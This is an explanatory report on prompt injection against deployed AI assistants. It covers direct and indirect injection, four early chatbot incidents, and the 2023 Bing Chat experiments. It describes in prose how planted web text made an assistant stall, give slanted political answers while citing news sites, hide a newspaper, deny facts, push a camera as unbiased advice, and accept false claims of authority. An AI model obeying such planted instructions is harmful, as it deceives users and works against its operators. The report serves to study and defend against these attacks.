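# How simple prompt injection disrupts deployed AI systems and alters what they tell users

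## Injected instructions and the two kinds of harm

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. Its operator is whoever runs a service on top of it, such as a shop with a support chatbot. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, four months after the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again put prompt injection first on its 2026 list of security risks for applications that use language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

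Injection can have many effects, including data theft. Two of them concern the service a user receives: it can stop working properly, or it can keep working but give altered information.

### How an assistant assembles its context

A person who asks an assistant a question sees the question and the answer, but the model works from a longer text called the context. The context is all the text the model has when it writes an answer, and the service's software assembles it for each reply. It begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user writes to it. The conversation so far usually comes next, along with any material the software has fetched.

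*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this with a financial assistant (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its system prompt contains an instruction to be helpful and concise. When a user asks about the operating cash flow of a company called ACME, the software retrieves two documents on ACME's results from a database and adds them to the context, and the model answers from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Other products add more text to the context. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as search, email or code, receives the result of each step as text. Assistant memory, the facts and preferences that an AI assistant stores for use in later conversations, also enters the context as text.

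*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, represents the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the fetched data. Developers want the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as material. Damianakis and Psounis used several vendors' documents to rank how much authority each part should have. The system prompt ranks high, the user's message ranks in the middle, and retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and automatically stored memories have no authority.

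A model learns that ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes models as resolving conflicts between instructions by "learned heuristics rather than hard constraints". Engineers removed the same weakness from older technologies. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could command the switch by whistling. The phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can now pass such text to the database in a way that prevents it from being executed.

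Language models have no separate channel for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a word or part of one. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never remove it.

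Services label parts of the context with tags that mark one passage as the user's and another as the output of a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much those tags matter inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the trace each tag left in the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifiers over a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the tags were correct, 83% when the tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The passages registered as reasoning because of their style, and the tags had almost no effect. This test used one conversation and one small model, but the researchers found the same pattern in other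 models. The confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused the source least to 70% where it confused it most. A model's trained preference for the operator's instructions often holds, but it does not reliably stop injected ones.

### Direct, indirect and simple injection

In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the injected instructions. In indirect injection, a third party places them in material the system reads, such as a web page, email or document. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection. Someone who injects directly needs only to be able to use the service, while the third party needs what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the power to change something the model will later read. The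 victims usually differ too. When a person misdirects a shop's chatbot, the altered answer appears on their own screen, and the shop bears most of the consequences. Indirect injection often harms an innocent user.

The third party who plants text can be an insider, such as an employee. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an email system that treats messages from colleagues as trusted and all others as untrusted, and warns that messages labeled trusted can still be harmful. A borderline case is a user who copies a passage from a website and pastes it into a chatbot without having read the instruction inside it. This belongs with indirect injection because a third party planted the instruction, even though the user pasted it. The vendors' ranking supports this classification, since it gives no authority to text quoted inside a user's message.

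Simple injections are written in ordinary sentences, without optimisation or access to the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish these manual attacks from optimisation-based ones, in which a program searches through candidate strings, sometimes using the model's parameters. Greshake and colleagues wrote their injections by hand, found that they often worked on the first try, and left the spelling mistakes in to illustrate this.

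A "simple" injection takes little effort to write, but it may not succeed. Rijo cites a benchmark from Meta in which low-effort, human-written injections partially succeeded in up to 86% of realistic cases. Damianakis and Psounis gathered the entries to two public injection competitions and found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. The figures come from different systems and different measures of success, and "partial" success can include a wide range of outcomes. Ordinary language also allows injections to be worded in many ways. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible texts 50 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any list of forbidden phrases to cover.

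### Availability and integrity

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. Availability harm means that the system becomes slow, costly, unhelpful or unusable for legitimate users. Vassilev and colleagues list proof-of-concept injections that require the model to complete a long task before answering, forbid it from using a function such as search, or corrupt the format of its output so that the next program cannot use it.

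In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose. The system still answers, but its answers are altered to serve the attacker. Researchers have used such attacks to make systems give wrong summaries and leave a particular source out of their answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that such changes "may not be obvious to the end user".

The third category for indirect injection is privacy compromise, in which an attacker extracts information they have no right to see. This report does not cover it. For generative AI in general, NIST adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions on what a model will produce.

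The distinction between availability and integrity harms is not always clear. In one test, Greshake and colleagues used injected text to corrupt an assistant's search queries. The searches returned irrelevant pages, and the assistant sometimes made up an answer and cited those pages as its source. Giving the user false information looks like an integrity harm, but Greshake and colleagues classified the test under availability because the falsehood was a by-product of breaking the search. It is also an availability harm under the definitions above, since nobody chose the invented answer or benefited from it.

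### Three things that resemble injection

An AI system can repeat a falsehood without following an injected instruction. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, gave an example in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, he published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself at the top. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it as fact. Nothing in his account suggests that the article contained any instruction to AI systems. They treated the page as information, as their designers intended. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the top spot with her own article, but failed. Germain guesses that this was because his claim had by then appeared in several places, including the BBC's own debunking of it. If so, the outcome depended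 on how the systems weigh sources.

NIST defines indirect injection more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues include poisoning a RAG system's document store, even though a poisoned document may contain only false statements rather than instructions. The narrower definition has a practical advantage because the two problems need different remedies. A model that never followed instructions in fetched text would still have repeated Germain's ranking. OWASP's 2026 list also has a separate entry for misinformation.

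A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content it should refuse by getting past its guardrails, the filters or trained habits that block such content. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its method, in which the attacker's text overrides someone else's instructions. A customer who gets a support bot to recommend a competitor has injected a prompt without asking for anything dangerous. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model is a jailbreak but not an injection when there is no system prompt or user's request to override. Many attacks are both, and NIST classes the jailbreak as one kind of direct attack.

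Flooding a service with requests can also make it slow or expensive, and to a waiting user the result may look the same as an availability harm from injection. Flooding does this through volume, since each request can be ordinary and the model handles each one as its operator intended. OWASP lists it under "unbounded consumption", separately from prompt injection. An injected passage doesn't need volume, because it can take effect whenever the system retrieves it to answer a legitimate user's question.

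These distinctions are harder to apply when a page both makes a false claim and asks AI systems to repeat it. For example, a web page might falsely claim that a kettle has won a safety award and ask any AI system reading the page to tell shoppers about it. The request makes the page an attempted injection, because neither the assistant's operator nor the shopper meant the assistant to take instructions from the page's author. But if an assistant reads the page and mentions the award, that answer alone doesn't show whether the request caused it. To find out, a tester can run the same question many times against two copies of the page, one with the request and one without. If the assistant mentions the award equally often with both copies, the false claim alone explains the answer. If it mentions the award more often when the request is present, the difference between the two rates measures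 the injection's effect.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that instructions can be separated so neatly from false statements. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The request is routine, and its legitimacy depends on whether the approval is real. To test this, they wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authorisation to act. Two of Meta's injection detectors could barely distinguish the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

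The false clause itself did less damage than this might suggest. When the user had asked only for a reading task, such as a summary, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B model sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails with the clause and 49.8% of those without it. Most of the failure came from the model acting on an ordinary request that the user had never delegated to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reached 96.7% against an email assistant by using an automated loop that kept adjusting the false context, but that is no longer simple injection. Their objection is a good reason to distrust detectors that look for commanding language, but it still allows a workable rule: a false claim of permission attached to a request counts as injection, because the text is there to get the request carried out, while a false claim about a kettle with no request attached does not.

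### Four conditions for harm

Planted text does nothing by itself. For it to hurt anyone, four conditions have to hold.

- **The text reaches the system.** Somebody has to be able to write where the system reads, and the software then has to select that passage. A poisoned document that no search ever returns is harmless.
- **The model obeys it.** Models write with an element of chance, so obedience is a rate: the same text may work on one occasion and fail on the next.
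- **The effect gets past the defences.** A filter may catch the text on its way in or the altered answer on its way out, or the system's design may deny the model the action it attempts.
- **The user does not notice, or cannot work around it.** For integrity harm the important part is noticing. *The Devil is in the Context* separates injected text that the user can see from text that the display conceals, and a reader who sees a stray instruction on a page has some warning. For availability harm the user generally does notice, and the question becomes whether another route exists, such as opening the documents by hand.

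The chance of harm is the product of the four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the software fetches the passage containing a planted sentence for one question in ten, the model obeys the sentence 80% of the time, the defences miss half of the altered answers, and users fail to notice half of those. Harm then follows in 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2%, of cases. These numbers are invented, but they show why a high success rate in an experiment can overstate the risk. An experimenter who hands the text straight to a model sets the first probability to 1 and often leaves out the last two, so a high success rate shows only that the model often obeys. A low percentage can also mislead, because 2% of the questions put to a popular service may involve a great many people.

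### Levels of evidence

Public accounts of prompt injection mix three kinds of finding: attempts, where someone found planted text; demonstrations, where a test showed that the injection works; and confirmed harms, where real users were affected.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or roughly one in 100,000. These are attempts, since the scan shows that people write such text but not whether any system ever obeyed it. Greshake and colleagues' work on Bing Chat was a demonstration, which they conducted carefully by keeping their test pages on their own machines, where no other user's assistant could fetch them. A vendor's confirmation that an exploit works is also a demonstration, even when the flaw is severe and the product has millions of customers. A harm is confirmed once there is evidence that somebody used the exploit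 on a customer.

Security practitioners rank prompt injection as the greatest risk of language models, although recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The low count could mean that harm is rare, or that people seldom detect it. When a service stops answering, its users complain and the operator investigates. A user who receives a slanted but plausible summary has no reason to report it, so the low count is weaker evidence that integrity harms are rare than that availability harms are.

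## Public chatbots misdirected by their own users

The first prompt injections to make the news were direct, meaning that members of the public typed them into bots that companies had put online. In the four early cases below, from September 2022 to January 2024, these users acted out of amusement, curiosity or annoyance. They knew the altered answers were absurd, so nobody was fooled. Other users were still affected, because three of the bots went offline and the fourth hung until its server restarted.

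### The remoteli.io Twitter bot

Remoteli.io, a website that collected remote job ads, ran a Twitter bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that replied to tweets about remote work with cheerful generalities. On 12 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 ignoring its instructions because a user told it to. Three days later, Twitter users tried the same thing on the bot. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot shut down late that day, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). Willison says the company had released the bot only that day.

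Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot* recounts how users got the bot to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. In making the threat, GPT-3 followed both the user's instruction and the company's, so an injection can take effect without erasing the system prompt.

This is the clearest injection of the four, because the instruction that users overrode is known. The Decoder reproduces a tweet in which the bot repeated its original instructions to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, in the "we" form. A model can make up such instructions, but these match the bot's normal behavior.

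Willison told Ars Technica that the damage from an injection varies. If only the user sees the output, the worst likely result is an embarrassing screenshot. Remoteli.io was more exposed because its bot published every reply under the company's name. Ars Technica does not say who stopped the bot, but the company had a practical reason to act quickly, since some of the posts broke Twitter's rules and should have led to a ban, according to The Decoder.

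### MathGPT

MathGPT was a public web application that answered mathematics questions. GPT-3 was bad at exact calculation but fairly good at writing programs, so the application had GPT-3 turn each question into a short Python program. The server then ran the program and displayed the code with the answer. This made the answers more accurate, but it also meant that anyone who could steer the model's output could run a program on the server.

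MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes the attack on the application in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp suspected that the application ran whatever GPT-3 wrote, and on 28 January 2023 he confirmed it with a harmless test. He then got the model to write code that displayed the server's settings, including the API key that let the application use GPT-3 and charged the use to its account. Another injection produced a program that never finished, and the application stopped responding. The server eventually restarted, but MITRE does not know whether a person or an automatic process was responsible.

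Stumpp's test put MathGPT's computing time and money at risk, but he used up only computing time. With the key, he could have spent the application's whole GPT-3 budget, and MITRE (2023) warned that a malicious actor could have charged their own use to MathGPT's account.

MITRE classifies the case as an "exercise" rather than an "incident", and it is best read as a demonstration, though one carried out on a live service. Anyone who asked MathGPT a question while the endless program was running would have received no answer, but MITRE doesn't mention any affected users or say how long the outage lasted.

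Stumpp reported his findings to the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform that hosted it. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they filtered certain prompts and replaced the key, which made the exposed one useless. There is no record that they withdrew the application. A time limit on each program would have been a stronger remedy than the filter, because it would have ended the loop however the user phrased the request.

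Stumpp's text overrode the operator's instruction to translate a maths question into code, so this was injection. But a genuine maths question can also call for a calculation that never ends. The deeper fault was the server running the model's programs without supervision, and injection was the easiest way to exploit this.

### Chevrolet of Watsonville

Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a chatbot on its website to answer shoppers' questions. Fullpath, a company that sells marketing tools to dealers, had built the bot on ChatGPT. Chris White, a musician and software engineer, told Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) that he was looking at cars on the site on 16 December 2023 when the chat window came up. He noticed that it ran on ChatGPT and tested how general it was by asking about something unrelated to cars. Screenshots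 soon showed the bot writing Python code for the equations of fluid flow.

White's discovery spread across social media, and by the next day many others were trying the bot. One user got it to recommend a Ford pickup truck. Another, Chris Bakke, announced on 17 December that he had bought a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that the data scientist Colin Fraser convinced the bot that he was a manager at the dealership. He then negotiated the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with a restaurant dinner and a weekend at a luxury resort included.

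Only some of these cases were prompt injection. White made a plain request, and The Autopian observed at the time that the bot did not seem to rule out such questions. A bot with too wide a remit will answer them without anyone overriding its instructions. Fraser's exchange qualifies as injection because he falsely claimed authority to get a discount that no customer can authorise. The one-dollar Tahoe also qualifies, because Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a "tricky conversation" that led the bot to commit to a deal no dealership would intend. When Motor1 sought a similar deal on a Ford, the chatbots it tried refused.

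Fullpath learned of the problem from an automated alert about unusual traffic on a client's site. The Autopian reported more than 3,000 attempts that weekend. According to Gizmodo Australia, Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that people kept trying for hours, and that the bot resisted many attempts and never disclosed confidential dealership data. He had an interest in saying so, but his account is consistent with what happened. A bot that refused 99% of 3,000 attempts would still produce 30 bad replies, and a screenshot of one striking reply is enough to embarrass a company.

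The bot soon disappeared from the dealership's site. DailyAI reports that the dealership took it down, while Futurism reports that Fullpath switched it off. Fullpath told Gizmodo that the bot successfully served tens of thousands of shoppers every day, and that a new update identified pranksters and banned them automatically. Banning pranksters lets an operator keep the service running for everyone else, but it depends on telling them apart from shoppers, and White had started out as a shopper.

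### DPD

The parcel company DPD used an AI chatbot alongside human staff in its British online support. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the chatbot about a missing parcel. According to Fortune (2024), it could not help or connect him with a person, so he asked it for a joke. When he prompted it further, the chatbot wrote a poem about how bad the company was, swore, and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. He posted the screenshots on 18 January, and the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reported that one post about the exchange had 800,000 views within 24 hours.

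DPD told the BBC that it had run an AI element in its chat successfully "for a number of years" and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It disabled that element at once and began updating it. Customers could still reach human operators by telephone and on WhatsApp.

Whether Beauchamp's requests count as prompt injection depends on the instructions DPD had given the bot, which the company's statement did not describe. University of Sydney (2026) describes the exchange as a series of simple requests in which he asked the bot for a critical poem and then asked it to swear, and it did both. If DPD's system prompt covered parcels but not manners, the request for a poem overrode no instruction. Fortune, however, wrote that the bot broke from its programming, which implies that it violated an existing rule.

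The swearing is a stronger candidate for injection than the poem, because a company would plausibly ban bad language. But the label depends on where the ban came from. If DPD had written it into the system prompt, Beauchamp overrode the operator's instruction, which is injection. If it came only from the model's training, he got past a guardrail, which is a jailbreak. If the update had accidentally removed the ban, he did neither. DPD's explanation best fits the last possibility, though a company in its position would naturally prefer to blame an update.

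The definition of injection stops being useful if it is read broadly enough to cover every unwanted answer. It would then include White's Python code as well as the bot's insults about DPD, which the company plainly never intended. Operators can fix unwanted answers to plain requests by writing clearer instructions or giving the bot a narrower job, but a remedy for injection has to work even when the instructions are already clear.

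### Two routes to a lost service

MathGPT stopped because the injected instruction used up the server's time. The other three bots could still answer questions when they went offline. The dealership's and DPD's bots were withdrawn because of what they had said, and the timing suggests that remoteli.io's was too.

An outage like MathGPT's is a technical failure that can happen without anyone hearing about it, and a restart ends it, at least until someone repeats the trick. By contrast, an operator has no reason to withdraw a chatbot over an absurd answer until they hear about it. Restarting a withdrawn bot does not help because the same words might work again, so the service stays offline until the operator has changed the bot or regained confidence in it.

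Withdrawing a misdirected chatbot also extends the harm from altered answers to lost service. The dealership's bot gave altered answers to people who had asked for them, which by itself hurt hardly anyone. When the bot was taken down, every shopper on the site lost access to it, including those who had never heard of the prank. Willison's 2022 estimate that a private chat would yield nothing worse than an embarrassing screenshot was right about the immediate harm, but the embarrassment can then lead a company to withdraw the service from other customers.

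The loss of service at the dealership is a confirmed availability harm, caused at least partly by injection. DPD's customers also lost service, but injection has not been confirmed as the cause. The harm could be attributed to the operator instead of the injection, since none of these users is known to have wanted the bot gone and Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. However, customers lose access to the chatbot whatever the users intended.

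Withdrawal may still be the right decision. A bot that strangers can steer into making offers is a liability, and an outage does little harm where customers can get help another way, as DPD's could by telephone and WhatsApp. The harm is greater when a company has come to rely on the bot in place of staff, and Beauchamp had originally complained that he could not get through to a person. The number of customers who missed any of these bots is unknown.

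### Whether a company must keep its chatbot's promises

An absurd offer would do more than embarrass a company if the customer could enforce it. DailyAI reports that the Watsonville dealership honoured none of its bot's offers, and according to Futurism, Fullpath maintained that the one-dollar sale was not binding. Fullpath also pointed to a disclaimer on every chat that AI can be inaccurate and that shoppers should check all information with the dealership. Both companies are interested parties, so their positions do not settle whether the offers were legally binding.

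On 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in favour of an honest customer in a small-claims case over a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

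Moffatt won $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It compensated Moffatt for relying on wrong information rather than holding Air Canada to a bargain made by its chatbot. According to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. That matters little to the result, since the tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page.

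Moffatt relied on a plausible statement about fares. The ruling does not address what a company owes someone who knowingly steers a bot into offering a new car for a dollar.

A British case reported in 2026 comes closer to that situation, but the evidence is weak. The owner of an online shop wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked the shop's chatbot into a 25% discount, then 80%, and had ordered £8,000 worth of goods, according to dev.ua. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* (Hinojosa) reports that the customer spent an hour persuading the bot and got a coupon code from it. When the owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue. Both accounts rest on the owner's post, and nobody has confirmed the harm. The case may also not be prompt injection, because the haggling overrode an instruction only if the shop had told its bot not to give discounts.

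A better-documented case from 2026 involves no manipulation. Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto to buy back his 2021 BMW. He received an offer of $27,162.79, about $7,000 more than the dealership had been willing to pay, Yakin reports in *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations*. The dealership later revoked the offer, telling him that an AI chatbot had generated it by mistake, but has since reinstated the deal, according to *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot* (2026).

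Companies do not always honor what a chatbot promises a customer who asked in good faith. Moneywise reports that a homeowner in Utah asked his warranty company's chatbot whether he could just have the maximum payout of $3,000, and the chatbot agreed. When the money didn't arrive, he called the company, which refused to pay and said the chatbot had been "miscommunicating" with customers.

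## The 2023 experiments on Bing Chat

In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues, security researchers in Germany, showed that a stranger could misdirect someone else's assistant by writing on a web page. The people who misdirected the dealership's chatbot, by contrast, had to type to it themselves. The researchers tested Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine. Isolated signs of the problem had already appeared: Bing Chat had given hostile replies to one user after reading a critical post that the user had written about it, and other people had put instructions for it on their personal pages. Greshake and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of this technique, called indirect injection, on a deployed product.

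The first version of the paper by Kai Greshake and his fellow researchers, in February 2023, covered mock applications that they had built on an OpenAI model, with pretend search and email tools. Greshake said that they gained access to Bing Chat only after releasing that version, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. A demonstration was public by 1 March, and Willison called it "a really clever attack" in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. The fuller results appeared in a revised version of the paper that May.

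### How the tests worked

Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar. With the user's permission, the model read the open page so that the user could ask questions about it. The researchers wrote instructions into web pages stored on their own computers, where other users could not access them, then opened the pages in Edge and talked to the assistant as a user would.

A real attacker could do the same thing with a public website. According to Greshake's demonstration site, the visitor only had to chat while the page was open, even without asking about it. He told Vice that the attacker could also put the text in a comment on someone else's page. The injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page.

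Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which Microsoft had adapted for search. The model turned the conversation into a search query, the search engine ran it, and the model used the results to write an answer with citations. Planted text could interfere at any of these steps. One of Microsoft's guardrails ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that the model followed a jailbreak it read on a web page. The guardrail seems to have checked what the user typed but not what the model fetched.

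The researchers sorted the possible effects of an injection into six threats: gathering personal information, fraud, malware, intrusion into the victim's system, manipulated content and loss of availability. NIST's taxonomy later included many of the paper's techniques but grouped them by the attacker's goal. The researchers tested manipulated content and loss of availability only on Bing Chat, because their mock applications did no real work that an attack could disrupt.

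### Disrupting the service

The simplest way to disable Bing Chat was to plant text telling the model to finish a long job in the background before each answer. The assistant then often timed out without answering. The instruction could be brief, because a loop creates as much work as a long list of tasks. MathGPT had hung in a similar way, but there one program stopped the whole application, while the delay on Bing Chat affected only the researchers' own conversation. Greshake and colleagues warned that an attacker might use this kind of injection against the service itself, by making many users' assistants waste computing time at once.

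Another test exploited a fault that Twitter users had noticed. Bing Chat could not write a certain control marker, and a sentence containing the marker broke off. An injection that triggered this fault often reduced the assistant's reply to a set of search links with no text.

The researchers also tried to switch off search with planted text that told the model not to use it. This often worked, though not consistently. When it did, the assistant answered from what the model had learned in training, which could be out of date. The planted text also told the model to present these answers as search results. Another version left search on and made the assistant's answers short and uninformative.

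The last two tests left search running but corrupted either the query or the results. In one, the model altered its own query before sending it, so that the query looked normal on the screen but meant nothing to the search engine. In a conversation on 4 April 2023, only the year in the query survived, and the first source Bing Chat cited was timeanddate.com, a website about calendars and clocks. In the other test, the model garbled the text of the search results before reading them. When the researchers asked for a summary of an article, the model could sometimes guess the subject from words in the web address, but it could make the summary up if the address gave no clue.

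These corrupted searches are harder to notice than the other failures. When an assistant times out or returns bare links, the user can see that it failed and search by hand. After a corrupted search, the user may see a fluent, cited answer to the right question. The assistant still had the original question, so the invented answer stayed on topic, especially in Bing Chat's "Creative" mode. Bing Chat usually displayed its search terms, but in this test they looked correct and gave the user no warning. To notice the problem, the user would have had to open a cited page and find that it was unrelated to the answer.

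Greshake and colleagues cite a study of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, who found that the answers people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. So a polished answer with sources was poor evidence that the search was working, even when nobody had interfered with it.

### Altering the answers

In the integrity tests, the researchers deliberately changed the content of Bing Chat's answers. For the least specific test, they adapted a jailbreak into an injection that instructed the model to get things wrong but didn't specify which things. Bing Chat then gave summaries that contradicted the sources it cited or had nothing to do with them.

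The researchers planted a short biography of an imaginary user, either a liberal from San Francisco or a conservative from Texas, and told the model to agree with that person's views. They then asked how Donald Trump had handled COVID-19. Bing Chat said critics widely saw his response as "ineffective, chaotic, and misleading" when given the liberal biography, but said he had handled the situation "very well and courageously" when given the conservative one. It said it had found both answers through web search and cited three established news sites for each, including CNN, The New York Times and CNBC for the favourable answer.

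The biographies did not mention COVID-19 or any other topic to slant. The model inferred what such a person would like to hear, and it often did so again on other political subjects in the same conversation. Slanting answers this way takes little effort, since an attacker can describe a point of view once and leave the model to apply it to questions the attacker did not anticipate. A filter that looks for particular false claims would also be of limited use, because the planted text contained none.

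The researchers also injected an instruction for Bing Chat to hide The New York Times. When they asked for the day's headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat said that The New York Times was known for misinformation and had lost its credibility. They asked for evidence, and Bing Chat ran its own searches, then summarised a Wikipedia article on controversies involving the newspaper, along with the newspaper's published corrections. In one session it also cited a report that Twitter had removed the newspaper's "verified" badge, which had no bearing on whether its journalism was accurate.

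Most of that evidence was real. The newspaper had made errors and printed corrections, and a reader who followed the links would have found them. The answer misled through its selection of evidence, which is harder to detect than an invented fact because checking the citations does not expose it. The researchers were more worried by the searches, because a system that can search for support for an injected claim may become more convincing as its tools improve.

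Greshake and colleagues used a milder example for outright falsehood. The injection told Bing Chat to conceal that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and the assistant denied that he had won one when asked. It also misreported an article that it summarised correctly in a session without the injection. The researchers could not tell whether the planted text alone caused the wrong summary, because the conversation by then also contained the assistant's own false answers, and the model may have been building on those. If so, an injection's effects can continue after the planted text is gone, which fits Greshake's advice that the user has to clear the conversation as well as close the page.

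Almost anyone can check whether Einstein won a Nobel Prize, so this example would fool few people. The same method would be more dangerous with an obscure fact, or with a fact buried in a long document that the user asked the assistant to read.

Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated undisclosed advertising. They planted an instruction that made Bing Chat favour Fujifilm when the user asked which camera to buy, and present its advice as unbiased. Microsoft was already exploring advertisements in the chat, but an injected one would carry no label and would earn Microsoft nothing. The researchers also thought an attacker could defame a real person with targeted false summaries, but they chose not to produce an example because the subject was too sensitive.

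### What the tests could not measure

The researchers were the only users in these demonstrations, and they already knew what the planted text was meant to do. They published screenshots and descriptions but used words such as "often" instead of giving success rates, so a reader cannot tell whether an attack worked six times in ten or nine.

Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often users' ordinary questions set off the injection, or whether the deception holds up under further questions. They left this to later work because a conversation can go in many directions. They also admitted that the model sometimes told falsehoods too blatant for anyone to believe. Their results would have been hard to reproduce exactly even then, because Microsoft controlled the model's settings and could change the product at any time.

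Using the sidebar made the tests safe, but the researchers opened the poisoned page themselves, so the planted text was certain to be within the model's reach. They did not show that Bing Chat would find such a page in an ordinary search. Their results are still stronger evidence than a test on a bare model, because they used the actual product and their instructions had to get past whatever defences Microsoft had in place. When the researchers tried injections on another product, GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, the effect shrank considerably in larger programs.

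A later experiment measured the effect of an injection and included the missing search step, so nobody had to open a poisoned page. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put 50 pages of invented products and news on their own website and asked Bing's assistant to search it and recommend something. Without an injection, the assistant recommended their invented camera 34.0% of the time when it competed with real ones. With an injection on the camera's page, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

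This was also a demonstration, and most of the queries named the website to search, which real shoppers would rarely do. That made the attack easier, because a real attacker would first have to get the page high enough in the search results for the assistant to read it. Nestaas and colleagues found that the method also worked for more general queries. They also found that when several sellers planted competing instructions, Claude 3 Opus, which they tested through the search engine Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

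### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft told Vice in 2023 that it was "taking appropriate action to help protect customers", and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. According to Greshake's site, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from reading websites hosted on GitHub Pages, including his own. This would have blocked his demonstration but not an attacker who used a different host. Microsoft also fixed a separate flaw that let an injection steal data, about two months after a researcher reported it, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*.

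Microsoft does not appear to have published a fix for the altered answers or the disrupted searches. When Nestaas and colleagues reported their results in March 2024, a year after the first demonstration, the company acknowledged the problem and was still building protections.

Microsoft (2025) cites the 2023 paper in an account of its defences. The company says that it marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, and screens that text with a classifier. It expects some injections to get through, so it also designs its products to limit the damage, for example by blocking the routes through which a misdirected model could send data out. It counts an injection as a vulnerability only if there is a security impact, such as data theft or an action that the user did not intend.

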